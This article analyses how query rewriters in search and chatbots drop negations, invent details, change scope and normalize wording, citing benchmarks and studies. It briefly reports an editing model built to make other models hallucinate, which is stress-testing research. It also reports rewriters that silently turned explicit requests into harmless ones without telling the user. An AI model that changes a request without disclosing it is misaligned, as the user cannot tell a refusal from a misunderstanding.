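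Another suspected cause is an instruction to remove "irrelevant" details. People often mention a condition as if it were background: "My father uses a wheelchair and we're in Leeds on Monday. Which museums have a good café?" A rewriter told to cut the background might produce "Leeds museums good café". This drops the need for wheelchair access and also the day, which matters because some museums close on Mondays. The rewriter must decide what is relevant before anyone has looked for an answer. This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture. A fair test would run the same rewriter on the same questions with and without the instruction, then count the lost conditions.

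Finally, models may represent negation weakly. Petcu and colleagues describe two reasons for this in search models. The models learn to place texts with different content far apart, but "The box is locked" and "The box is not locked" have almost the same content, so they end up close together. Some popular training datasets also contain little negation, although they note that language models trained on huge amounts of web text have similar difficulties. Rewriting is easier in one respect than the search and answering tasks on which researchers have tested negation, because the rewriter only has to copy a "not" that is already in the question.

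### What search tests show about negation

A limited search found no study that counts how often current models drop a negation when they rewrite a question. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), on rewriting questions in several languages, comes close, but it evaluates whether rewrites preserve "critical semantic constraints", a broader category than negation. It reports that its trained rewriter keeps the meaning of the original questions. Most available figures on negation come from tests of search and answering without a rewriter.

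The best-known search test for negation is NevIR. Each item has two documents that are identical except for a negation, and two queries that each fit one of the documents. A model passes an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing scores 25%, because it has a one-in-two chance on each query. A model that ignores the negation scores lower, because it ranks the same document first both times and so always gets one query wrong.

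Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the original NevIR experiments and added newer models:

| How the model compares query and document | Example | NevIR score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts shared words | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Compares one embedding for each text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Compares one embedding for each text (best result) | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Processes the query and document together | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
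| Uses a language model to order the documents | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Uses a reasoning model to order the documents | o3-mini | 77.3% |

People score 100%. The models that do best are slow and expensive to run, so search systems can use them only to reorder a short list of documents found by a faster model. If the faster model ignored the negation, the right document may not be on that list.

Search errors can look like rewriting errors. A user who asks about flowers besides tulips and gets pages about tulips might blame the rewriter, although the rewrite may have contained "besides tulips" and the search model may have ignored it. With BM25, the phrase can even make the results worse, because the word "tulips" raises the rank of pages about tulips. A developer could reasonably leave the exclusion out of the search query, as long as the model that writes the answer still receives the original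 question.

Handling exclusion also seems to be a separate skill from understanding "not". Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four kinds of search model on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, a set of queries like the one about tulips, and then did the reverse. Training on one set improved results on that set, but only MonoT5-base, which processes the query and document together, also improved on the other. A rewriter that reliably keeps "not" might therefore still lose "besides", so a test would need to include both.

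General search benchmarks are unlikely to reveal either problem. Van den Elsen and colleagues note that MS MARCO, a large collection of real web queries, contains very little negation. Dropping every "not" from such a collection would hardly change a rewriter's average score.

### What answering tests show about negation

Language models still have trouble with negation when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation and asked again. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name any city except Madrid. The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

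To find out why, the researchers examined four smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect. The negation has three effects inside these models:

1. It weakens the components that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid".
2. It strengthens components that represent the type of answer, here a city.
3. It promotes a favourite alternative of that type, such as "Paris".

If the original answer is strong enough, the model repeats it despite the weakening. This fits another finding from the same study, that models repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it the first time. They also repeat it more often when it is the alternative they favour most.

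These failure rates don't carry over to rewriting, because people rarely ask questions like "What isn't the capital of Spain?" and a rewriter can copy a question without having to suppress an answer. A rewriter might still replace a rare negated question with the more common version that lacks the negation, but the study doesn't test this.

A much larger study found only a weak link between negation and wrong answers. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 369,837 questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o paraphrased each question and answered six of the paraphrases, and the more answers it got wrong, the riskier the researchers rated the question. Questions containing negation had 36% higher odds of a riskier rating, while questions that weren't specific enough had more than double the odds. The correlation between negation and risk was only 0.028, where 1 is perfect,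 and Watson and colleagues call the association minimal.

The correlation may be small partly because few questions contain a negation. A rare feature can't explain much of the overall risk, even if it matters whenever it occurs. Still, if GPT-4o had dropped most negations while paraphrasing, the effect on the answers would probably have been larger.

The study produced more than two million rewrites, six per question, but it measured wrong answers and didn't count lost negations. It kept only paraphrases that scored high enough on similarity to the original question, and 60% of that score came from text-embedding-3-large, which did worse than guessing on NevIR. A paraphrase that had lost its "not" might well have passed.

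### Omitted conditions in answers

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) tests a wider range of conditions. Its benchmark, FAITHQA, has 20,068 problems, including questions that combine several requirements. One asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and weren't born in England or Portugal. Hao and colleagues call it omission when a model ignores part of the question and misinterpretation when it responds to something the question doesn't contain.

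On factual questions with several conditions, GPT-4o gave an answer that met every condition 49% of the time, compared with 57% for Llama 3 70B, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Mistral 7B. These models all date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so current models may do considerably better.

Hao and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their conclusion that performance falls as the number of conditions rises. On history questions, GPT-4o's share of perfect answers fell from 70% with up to four conditions to 43% with more than four, but Llama 3 70B's rose from 52% to 63%.

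The study introduced the Constraint Score to grade the answers. GPT-4o splits the question into conditions and sorts them into three groups: mandatory (place, time, subject and action), important (quantities and qualifiers) and optional (anything else). It then judges whether the answer meets each condition. The score is the weight of the conditions met divided by the weight of all conditions, multiplied by 10.

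Exclusions belong to the optional group, which matters for dropped negations. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and apply them to the question about explorers:

- Mandatory: European explorers, sailed around the world, before the 18th century (3 × 3 = 9)
- Important: three names (2)
- Optional: not born in England or Portugal (1)

If an answer included Francis Drake, who was born in England, but met every other condition, it would score 11 / 12 × 10 = 9.2. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence to the key conditions, even though a user who had ruled out English explorers would call the answer wrong. The share of perfect answers doesn't have this weakness, because it counts only answers that score 10.

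Measured against human grades for 1,000 answers, the Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with 4.72 when a model simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. But the human graders followed the same scoring method, so the comparison shows that GPT-4o applied the method much as people would, not that exclusions deserve a low weight.

In FAITHQA, the answering model receives the whole question, so the benchmark's figures don't measure rewriting. An answer that includes Drake looks the same whether a rewriter dropped the exclusion or the answering model ignored it. Some answers contain evidence of which error occurred. Hao and colleagues found that models often give an answer along with a note that it doesn't quite fit, especially when the answer is someone famous. Asked for explorers from Spain, GPT-4o named Magellan and added that he was born in Portugal. If an answer mentions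 the condition it breaks, the answering model probably received that condition, so the error is more likely to be in the answering than in the rewrite.

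## Invented details and changes of scope

An invented detail is content in a rewrite, such as a place, date, motive or symptom, that neither the original question nor its context supports. The detail may happen to be true. For example, if a rewriter adds "for families" to a hotel search when the user has given no reason for it, the phrase is invented even if the user has children.

Most invented details narrow the question because they act as extra conditions. Suppose someone asks which museums in Leeds open on Mondays, and the rewriter adds "free". Every result will fit the original question, but the list will leave out museums that open on Mondays but charge for entry.

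An added detail occasionally broadens the question instead of narrowing it. For example, "museums or galleries" covers more places than "museums". A detail added inside a negation can also have this effect. "Which museums don't allow photography?" covers only museums with a complete ban, while "Which museums don't allow flash photography?" also covers those that ban only flash. In a word-matching search, an extra word mostly reorders the results rather than excluding any, but a page that drops to sixtieth place is unlikely to reach the answering model.

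An invented detail can also insert a false premise. Suppose a traveller asks, "Does the Cedar have a shuttle to the station?" and the rewriter produces "What time does the Cedar's shuttle leave for the station?" If there is no shuttle, the correct answer to the original question is "no", but no departure time would be a correct answer to the rewrite. A system that doesn't check the premise may give the timetable of another hotel's shuttle. The museum list was incomplete but correct, whereas this answer would be false and could leave the traveller waiting for a shuttle that doesn't exist.

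### The failing API call

An older version of Cloudflare's documentation illustrates rewriting with a programmer's question about an API call, which is a request from one program to another. The question "how do i make this work when my api call keeps failing?" becomes "API call failure troubleshooting authentication headers rate limiting network timeout 500 error".

The user mentioned only the failure. The additions differ in what they contribute to a search and in what would happen if someone took them for facts about the user's problem:

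| Added term | Meaning | Use in a search | Effect if taken as a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| troubleshooting | finding and fixing a fault | restates what the user wants | none |
| authentication headers | the part of a request that identifies the caller | finds pages about one common cause | the user checks their access key |
| rate limiting | the service refuses callers who send too many requests | finds pages about another cause | the user sends fewer requests |
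| network timeout | no reply arrives in time | finds pages about another cause | the user checks the connection |
| 500 error | a code that reports a fault inside the server | finds pages about server faults | the user waits for the provider to fix it |

Cloudflare describes the additions as relevant technical terms and "likely causes". That fits the three in the middle of the table, but the 500 error is a symptom. The user would have seen that code and didn't mention it.

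Together, the terms make little sense as a description of one failure. A server normally returns the code 401 when it rejects a caller's credentials and 429 when it enforces a rate limit, while a call that times out may return no code at all. The variety is useful for searching, though, because the user hasn't said what went wrong and the documentation may describe several faults.

The additions could still make the search worse. Cloudflare's service converts the whole rewrite into one embedding, so the guesses shift the search towards their subjects. If the cause is a misspelt web address, the page that explains it may rank lower than with the user's own vague words. Cloudflare gives no measurements for the example, so it doesn't show how often the guesses help.

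Whether invented details mislead the user depends on what the answering model receives. According to Cloudflare's *System prompt*, a page about the instructions developers can give the models, the answering model receives the original question and the retrieved passages. It can therefore present the causes as possibilities, or ask for the error code. If it received only the rewrite, it might begin, "Since you are getting a 500 error, the fault is on the server." A user with an expired access key would then wait for a server repair instead of renewing the key.

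Cloudflare has since removed the example and changed the feature. According to its newer documentation, the service uses the first message of a conversation as it is and rewrites only follow-up questions. If a user asks what Cloudflare Workers is and then asks "How do I deploy one?", the second question becomes "deploy Cloudflare Worker getting started". The product name comes from the conversation, but "getting started" is added. The addition is reasonable, since someone who has just asked what a product is has probably never used it.

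Like Query2Doc, the search method HyDE uses invented content by design, searching with a language model's guess at the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives sample code that adds this guess to a list containing the original question and several paraphrases. The text warns that such expansion finds more of the relevant documents but can add noise. A wrong guess does little harm here, because the system uses it only to find documents and never treats it as something the user said.

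### Additions with some support

A user's history complicates the definition, because almost any addition may relate to something the user once did. In *WeFair*'s crepe cake example, nothing in the user's history supports "dairy-free". The phrase "how to make" does come from the history, but adding it changes the task.

An addition therefore needs evidence in the context, and that evidence has to concern what the user wants now. A program that looked for the source of each added word would catch "dairy-free" but accept "how to make". The second check seems harder, since every rewriter that *WeFair* tested added details from the history that didn't fit the current need more often than details with no source at all. This comparison understates the difference, because "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" fails both checks but *WeFair* counts it only as an unsupported addition.

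*WeFair* also describes real searches on the Chinese platform WeChat, which show how much a history can support:

- A user typed "anggwe". Their history included articles from the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, often shortened to "Angew", and the rewriter changed the query to "angew". The comparison system had returned videos about Engwe electric bikes. The history decides between two possible corrections, and the rewrite adds nothing else.
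- A user searched for "Hangzhou Foreign Languages School" after watching hiring notices from other employers, and the rewriter added "recruitment". Notices about teaching jobs replaced an encyclopedia video and advice on enrolment.
- A user searched for "education account" after looking for the account of a particular city's education bureau. The rewriter produced "Education Bureau video account" without the city. The bureau's videos had held the top two places in the comparison system, but with the rewrite they were missing from the first six.

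*WeFair* classes the school search as an improvement, but it measures the improvement against a need inferred from the same history. The hiring notices make an interest in jobs likely, but the user could still be a parent looking for both a job and a school. When selecting training examples, *WeFair* required more than an isolated mention or a broad past interest to justify an added detail, which is a sensible minimum standard.

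The bureau search shows a different problem. The rewriter's additions were all correct and made the query look specific, but the query left out the one detail that identified the account.

### Assumptions in rewritten chatbot prompts

When a rewriter prepares a prompt for a chatbot, the chatbot also answers whatever the rewriter added. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and the University of Maryland, examined this using WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. One of the prompts is just "Ruleta Casino".

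The experiment worked backwards from complaints:

1. The researchers selected English conversations in which a message suggested that the user was dissatisfied.
2. They took the user's previous message, which had led to the unsatisfactory response, and gave it to a rewriter along with the conversation up to that point.
3. The rewriter decided whether the prompt needed changes. If it did, the rewriter listed what could be improved and any assumptions it had to make, then wrote a new version that was meant to keep the user's intent.
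4. A chatbot responded to the new version, and GPT-4o compared this response with the one in the original conversation on a five-point scale.

The study covered 4,927 conversations from the five most common categories in the sample, which were about software, writing, technology and mathematics. A rewrite won if GPT-4o preferred the new response. In the middle column of the table, the same model wrote the rewrite and responded to it, and the range runs from that model's worst category to its best. In the last column, GPT-4o wrote all the responses.

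| Rewriter | Wins when it also responds | Wins when GPT-4o responds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3–86.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.7–80.0% | not reported |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.8–74.3% | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7–55.8% | 58.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 40.8–46.5% | 66.8% |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that even small models can rewrite prompts well, and that the two smallest lost in the middle column because they were weak chatbots. That is plausible, but it also means the win rate depends heavily on which model responds. The original responses came from the logged conversations, and each had apparently disappointed a user, so GPT-4o might have beaten many of them without any rewriting. The main results don't include the comparison needed to isolate the effect of the rewrite, in which the same chatbot answers both the original prompt and the rewritten one.

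The scoring could also favour a changed question. GPT-4o saw each response together with the prompt that had produced it, so a good response to a slightly different request might still win. As a check, five of the researchers compared responses from 100 of the conversations themselves. They gave extreme scores in 12% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Excluding the cases that the researchers scored as ties, their scores agreed moderately well with GPT-4o's (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

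The annotators found possible assumptions in 74 of the same 100 conversations and rated them "very" plausible in 65% of those cases. Some were fairly safe, such as that the user wanted a story to continue in the same style. Others were specific guesses, such as that the user had Excel 2016. The rewrite with the Excel guess led to a worse response, but Sarkar and colleagues found no clear correlation between how plausible an assumption was and whether the response improved.

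To check whether the rewrites preserved intent, at least two annotators compared each one with the original prompt and scored it from 1 to 3. The average was 2.5 or 3 for 74% of the rewrites, 2 for 21% and lower for 5%. Sarkar and colleagues call the rewrites "overwhelmingly" intent-preserving. The 74% may be generous, because an average of 2.5 can mean that one of two annotators gave only the middle score, and because the annotators were judging their own method.

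Both figures are 74 by coincidence. Together they imply that at least 48 of the 100 rewrites involved an assumption and still scored 2.5 or more, so the annotators evidently accepted many additions as consistent with what the user wanted. A stricter test that counted every unsupported condition as semantic drift would probably have found more drift.

There is still a good case for the study's favourable conclusion. A chatbot that receives "Ruleta Casino" has to guess what the user wants whether or not a rewriter guesses first. The annotators judged that only a few rewrites clearly lost the user's intent. Rewrites also did better in conversations of five or more turns for every model except Ministral 3B, and GPT-4o mini's win rate rose from 68% to 81%. One would expect this if rewriters draw on the conversation, because a longer one gives them more evidence of what the user wants.

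The failures also fit this explanation. In software conversations, the rewrites with low intent scores were often attempts to make the prompt more specific or to state the user's goal. Most rewrites that kept the intent only improved the prompt's structure or made it more concise, which requires no new information. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

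Most of the low scores, however, came from writing requests, usually because the user had asked for explicit or inappropriate content and the rewriter turned the request into an acceptable one. A company may have good reasons to refuse such a request, but a user who receives a harmless story without explanation can't tell whether the system refused the request or misunderstood it.

### Scope changes without an invented detail

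A rewrite can cover more or fewer cases than the original question even if every word in it seems to come from the question. These invented examples show the main ways in which this happens:

| Change | Original question | Rewrite | Legitimate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| General term to subtype | Can I take a pet on the ferry? | taking a dog on the ferry | the user has said that the pet is a dog |
| Specific term to category | Can I take an electric scooter on the ferry? | taking vehicles on the ferry | the answering system still checks the rule for scooters |
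| Different time | Does the ferry run on Sundays? | Sunday ferries in summer | the user is travelling in summer |
| Different population | How much is a ferry ticket? | adult ferry fare | the user is asking for an adult |
| Open choice settled | Which is the best ferry to the island? | fastest ferry to the island | the user has said that speed matters most |

The line between invented details and changes of scope isn't sharp. "Summer" is an added word and "dog" is a replacement, but both exclude cases the user may have meant. A user with a cat would get an answer about dogs and might follow it.

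A date is often the easiest addition to justify, because the question may contain a word such as "latest" or "now" that depends on the date. When ChatGPT adds "2025" to a search for the latest drugs that target CCR8, the word "latest" supports the addition if the current year is 2025. If the question has no such word, adding the current year excludes older pages that may still be correct.

In a document search, a rewrite that is too narrow usually does more harm than one that is too broad. If the system searches for vehicles on ferries, the answering model can pick out the rule for scooters from the results, as long as it still has the original question. But when the system searches only for dogs and no retrieved page contains the rule about cats, the model can't recover it. A broad search can also fail, because the model may receive ten passages that are all about cars and never see the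 rule for scooters.

Some rewriters deliberately change the scope to find documents that the first query missed. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that lets the model replace a term with its category or a subtype, make a name vaguer or more precise, switch between "what", "how" and "why", and add or modify conditions such as time and place. Another prompt checks whether a new query is too similar to an existing one, so an equivalent rewrite would count as a failure. This is reasonable when the new queries supplement the original question, but the same changes would be dangerous if the rewrite replaced it. For example, changing "Why does the ferry stop at night?" to "How does the ferry stop at night?" keeps the subject but produces a different question.

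*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an editing model that rewrites prompts to make other models invent facts. One rewrite broadens a question about a particular angle cut into a request for a step-by-step guide to calculating and cutting roof angles. The guide gives a model more room to make things up than the original question, which was tied to specific material. The example shows that broadening a question can be harmful, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewriters broaden questions, because this editor was trying to cause errors.

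### Step-back questions

A step-back question is deliberately broader than the original. *Take a Step Back* (2023) defines it as a question derived from the original at a higher level of abstraction. In the paper's example, a question about which school Estella Leopold attended during a particular period becomes a question about her education history.

The model first writes the broader question and retrieves the relevant facts, then uses them to reason about the original question. The premise is that the broader question is usually much easier. That makes sense here because a biography is more likely to list a person's schools than to discuss a few specific months.

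A full education history with dates would contain the answer to the original question, though the two questions are not equivalent. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's terms, the broader question then entails the narrower one. Some step-back questions don't entail the original. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a question about a specific chemical reaction, where the model first retrieves the general principles governing such reactions. The principles don't contain the answer, so the model still has to apply them to the specific reaction.

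In both examples, the broader "step-back" question is legitimate because the system returns to the original one. If the system answered only the step-back question, the user who asked about one school would receive a whole education history and could probably find the answer in it. The user who asked about a reaction would receive a general explanation of the chemistry and would have to work out the answer from that.

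### Open choices

A rewriter can resolve an ambiguity without adding any obvious detail. "What is the biggest city in Canada?" could refer to population or area, and a rewriter that writes "most populous" has chosen one. Most people who ask probably mean population, but a planner comparing land use might mean area. The rewrite is legitimate if the conversation has made clear which one the user means, or if both readings lead to the same answer. It is less harmful if the answer mentions the choice, because a user who meant area can then ask again.

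*ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) tests how systems handle underspecified questions about tables, which they can't answer properly until the user clarifies something. The researchers generated the questions from templates and had Qwen2.5-72B rephrase them to sound more natural. To keep the model from making the questions specific, they gave it a list of forbidden words containing the names of the columns a user might have meant. For example, if a question about Canada could refer to either the "population" or the "area" column, the rewrite could contain neither word.

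The precaution shows why an instruction to preserve the meaning may not be enough, though it doesn't show how often the model would have made the choice without it. Naming a column makes a question clearer, and a rewriter meant to improve wording can easily treat vagueness as a fault. Vague questions also cause trouble in search. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) name ambiguity as one of two conditions under which adding terms with a language model fails.

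### Instructions that invite additions

Some additions happen because a developer asked for them. An instruction such as "add relevant context" works if the rewriting model has that context, but a model without it can comply most easily by making some up.

Cloudflare's documentation includes sample instructions for the rewriter to add "relevant synonyms and related terms" and, where applicable, technical vocabulary. In the accompanying example, "how to fix a bike tire that's gone flat" becomes "bicycle tire repair puncture fix patch inflate maintenance flat tire inner tube replacement". "Puncture" is close to a synonym, but "inner tube replacement" is a particular repair, and some bicycle tires have no inner tube. Both count as related terms under the instructions. The rewriter must also maintain all important meaning from the original, but a rewrite could keep the whole question, add a false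 detail, and still comply.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of Japanese language models, includes more explicit prompts for rewriting questions and answers for training. The rewriter must keep all the background information in the original and, if important context is missing, "insert a short neutral description" that makes the task solvable. For example, if the original question is "Why does my function return nothing?" and includes no code, the rewriter might add that the function calculates a total but lacks a return statement.

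This is acceptable for training data because the rewriter also writes a new answer to match the revised question, and no user needs help with a real function. In a live chatbot, the same instruction would produce a confident answer about code that the user never wrote. The word "neutral" doesn't prevent this, because a description can be neutral in tone and still be false.

Sarkar and colleagues' prompt allows the rewriter to add information, but the rewriter must flag that it has done so, list each assumption and rate how plausible it is. A developer could use this list to decide when to ask the user, although the ratings come from the model that made the assumptions.

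The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* forbid invented details but still call for some additions. The rewriter must ask for a table if it decides one would help. For travel and product research, it should prefer official websites to sites that aggregate information. The user may have requested neither. A table rarely changes which facts are correct, but the preference for official sites could matter to someone who wants independent reviews.

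OpenAI warns that leaving unstated preferences open, as these instructions require, often makes the report long, slow and more expensive. Its example is the request "help me plan a trip to france", which gives no dates, budget or interests, so the rewriter produces a prompt that allows for many kinds of trip. OpenAI's alternative is to question the user first, as ChatGPT does. In the example, the user replies that they want to visit Paris and Nice in August with a friend, spend less than $1,500 over seven days excluding flights, and enjoy history, food, wine and hiking. The rewriter can then write a specific prompt without inventing any of these details.

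## Replacing unusual wording with common wording

Normalization replaces a question's wording with more common or more formal wording. Suppose a user types "Can I prepone my dentist appt?", where "prepone" is Indian English for moving something to an earlier time. If the rewriter produces "Can I move my dentist appointment to an earlier time?", the question keeps its meaning, and a search is more likely to find the clinic's page on changing appointments. If it produces "Can I postpone my dentist appointment?", it has swapped a rare word for a common one that looks similar but means the opposite.

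The first rewrite harmlessly standardizes the wording, because any acceptable answer to it is also an acceptable answer to the original. The second replaces the user's question with a more familiar one. Anyone who saw only the rewrites would find them equally sensible.

Replacing single unusual words with common ones is an established task called lexical normalization, which turns "tmrw" into "tomorrow". *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), a benchmark for the task, includes a baseline that replaces each word with its most frequent replacement in the training data. In English, such a rule might turn "wont" into "won't", which is usually right but wrong in "as was his wont". The paper's method marks the words that a language model should change, partly to avoid overnormalization, which means changing words that needed no correction. A typical question rewriter gets no such marks and rewrites the whole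 question.

### Why models favour familiar wording

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast amount of writing, so it gives high probabilities to common phrases. When it rewrites a question, the user's words in its input make copying likely, but its training favours more common wording. Suppose the user wrote "prepone", and after "Can I" the rewriter gives "prepone" a probability of 60% and "postpone" 25%. If it always picks the most likely word, it copies "prepone" correctly. If it samples words according to their probabilities, as many systems do to vary their text, it writes "postpone" a quarter of the time, which reverses the meaning of the question.

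Instructions can make a model even more likely to replace unusual wording. A model told to improve clarity may replace odd words as if they were errors, and some methods, such as Rephrase and Respond, aim for phrasing that models handle well. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from related tasks, such as compressing passages and solving altered puzzles.

### The case for normalization

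Answering systems often do handle common wording better. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o mini rephrase school mathematics problems, ten times in simpler, more common words and ten times in rarer, more complex ones. They scored each version by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies in general text and kept the most common and the least common version. Three people then checked that both still meant the same as the original. The models solved more problems in the common wording:

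| Model | Least common wording | Most common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

On commonsense questions the gain was about two percentage points. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

The comparison also favors normalization more than a live system would, because it starts from a version deliberately filled with rare words, while most users already write in fairly common ones. More importantly, the gain applies only to the 738 of 1,319 problems that passed the check on meaning. A single annotator's doubt was enough to discard a problem, and the version with rare words may have been the one that changed the meaning, so the 44% discarded can't be read as the share of ordinary rewrites that change the question. But Lu and colleagues considered the check necessary because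 paraphrasing can change the meaning, and a chatbot that rewrites a question in a fraction of a second has no panel of annotators. Their frequency score couldn't replace the panel because it ignores word order, so "Can a tenant sue a landlord?" and "Can a landlord sue a tenant?" get the same score.

### Three search collections

In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Varun Kotte of Adobe tested query rewriting in document search. He instructed a small model, Ministral 8B, to improve each query for retrieval, "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context". The model received none of the documents, and its single rewrite replaced the original query in the search.

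The study used two search models that compare embeddings, MPNet and BGE, each in its released version and in a version with extra training on financial questions. The last column averages the change in nDCG@10 over these four:

| Collection | Content | Queries | Documents | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | questions about personal finance and investing | 648 | 57,000 | −9.0% |
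| SciFact | scientific claims written by experts | 300 | 5,000 | +0.3% |
| TREC-COVID | questions about the pandemic | 50 | 171,000 | +5.1% |

All four search models did worse on FiQA with the rewritten questions. The released MPNet's score fell from 0.500 to 0.448 (p < 0.001). Rewrites by GPT-4o mini also lowered MPNet's score, by 7.7%, so the result doesn't depend on one weak rewriter. There was no significant effect on SciFact.

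The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain. The released MPNet's score rose from 0.513 to 0.559, but the p-value of 0.024 is above the 0.017 threshold Kotte used to account for testing three collections. Nearly all of the average gain came from the two versions of MPNet, which improved by 8.9% and 10.6%. BGE, which began with a much higher score, changed by +1.7% and −0.7%. As with SPLADE in the earlier comparison of search engines, a model that already handles varied vocabulary seems to gain less from a rewriter.

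The effects also varied by question, which the averages don't show. With the released MPNet, rewriting made the results worse for 225 of the financial questions, better for 122, and left 301 about the same.

### Four patterns of failure

Kotte read the 20 financial rewrites that did the most damage and found four patterns. In each of these examples, the score fell to zero, meaning that no relevant document remained in the first ten results:

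| Pattern | Original question | Score before | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology drift | Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA? | 1.00 | How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA? |
| Context injection | How does "taking over payments" work? | 0.83 | What is the process for "taking over payments" in e-commerce platforms? |
| Over-specification | Tax: 1099 paper form | 0.63 | Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions |
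| Over-formalization | Does doing your "research"/"homework" on stocks make any sense? | 1.00 | Is conducting independent research on stocks beneficial? |

The rewrite about payments is clearly a different question. The original was about personal finance, such as taking over the payments on another person's car loan, but the rewriter added an online shop. The tax rewrite drifted too. The rewriter picked one of the many 1099 forms, which report different kinds of income to the US tax authority, and dropped "paper", although the relevant document is about printing the forms.

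The rewritten question about homework, by contrast, stays close in meaning to the original. It replaces "doing your homework" with the stiffer "conducting independent research", and "make any sense" with "beneficial". A person who could answer one question could answer the other, even if the quotation marks in the original hint at scepticism or "independent" adds something. The search still failed completely, because the relevant document contains the phrase "doing your homework".

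So a search score can fall from 1.00 to zero even when the question's meaning hasn't changed, and a higher score doesn't prove that the meaning was preserved. On TREC-COVID, changing "rapid testing" to "rapid diagnostic tests" raised a score from 0.21 to 0.54. If the user also wanted to know about testing whole populations for past infection, that rewrite narrowed the question. The 9% loss on FiQA therefore measures damage to search and can't be read as a rate of semantic drift. The four patterns can't be used to estimate that rate either, because they come from the worst 20 cases.

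### Transfers and rollovers

"Transfer" and "rollover" have different meanings in US tax law, according to the *IRA one rollover per year rule* page from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. An IRA is an individual retirement account with tax advantages, and a Roth IRA is one type. In the basic rollover, the saver receives money from an IRA and pays it into another eligible plan within 60 days. If the institution that holds one IRA sends the money directly to the institution that holds another, this "isn't a rollover".

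Confusing a rollover with a direct transfer can cost a saver money. A saver may make only one rollover between IRAs in any 12-month period, but direct transfers have no such limit. A second rollover within that period can make the amount taxable, and an extra 10% tax may apply for early withdrawal. Any money that isn't allowed in the new account can also be taxed at 6% for each year it stays there.

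The difference between "transfer" and "rollover" doesn't always matter. For example, the yearly limit doesn't apply when someone moves savings from a traditional IRA to a Roth IRA, which the IRS calls a conversion. The user also doesn't say where the stock is now. If it is in an ordinary brokerage account rather than a retirement plan, "rollover" is wrong, but "transfer" in its everyday sense still fits.

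The rewrite has drifted because it excludes cases that the user's wording allowed. It also has a fault unrelated to the tax terms, since "How can I" implies that the move is possible, when the user was asking whether it was.

However, none of this explains the score, because the relevant document uses only the word "transfer" and even a perfect synonym might have scored just as badly.

### Common words and matching words

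According to Kotte, rewriting a query improves results when it brings the wording closer to the vocabulary of the documents and worsens them when it moves the wording further away. Nearly every rewrite replaced some words, whether or not the results improved, so the effect must depend on the direction of the change.

The study measures direction with a corpus term frequency ratio, which divides the new word's frequency in the collection by the old word's. A ratio above 1 means the new word is more common. Suppose a collection contains "COVID-19" 60,000 times and "2019-nCoV" 1,500 times. Replacing "2019-nCoV" with "COVID-19" gives a ratio of 60,000 / 1,500 = 40. If the same rewrite also replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", which is ten times rarer in the collection, the ratio for that change is 0.1. The ratio for the whole query is the geometric mean of the two, √(40 × 0.1) = 2.

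In one real query, a user asked which biomarkers predict a severe course of "2019-nCOV" infection, using an early name for the virus. Most of the documents use "COVID-19", and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87 after the rewriter switched to that term. The old term names the virus and the new one names the disease, but a question about severe illness concerns the same patients either way, so the switch helped without changing what the user was asking.

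Documents on COVID-19 mostly use the same name for it, so the most common name is a good guess. The user who asked about a Roth IRA needed a document that used the user's own word, "transfer", so no other word could have matched it better. Kotte gives no ratio for "transfer" and "rollover", but even a high one wouldn't have helped, because the ratio is based on word counts across the whole collection and the document with the answer never uses "rollover".

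Across all queries, the ratio separates good rewrites from bad ones only loosely. These are the medians for the released MPNet:

| Collection | Results got worse | Results improved | Results unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 1.01 | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| SciFact | 0.74 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.81 |

In every collection, the rewrites that improved results moved further towards common words than those that made them worse. But on TREC-COVID, rewrites that made no difference had the highest median. The study's summary gives a much larger difference for that collection, with an average ratio of 1,153 for queries whose results improved and 2.7 for those whose results got worse. The medians are the better guide, because a single ratio of about 27,600 among the 24 improved queries would be enough to produce an average of 1,153.

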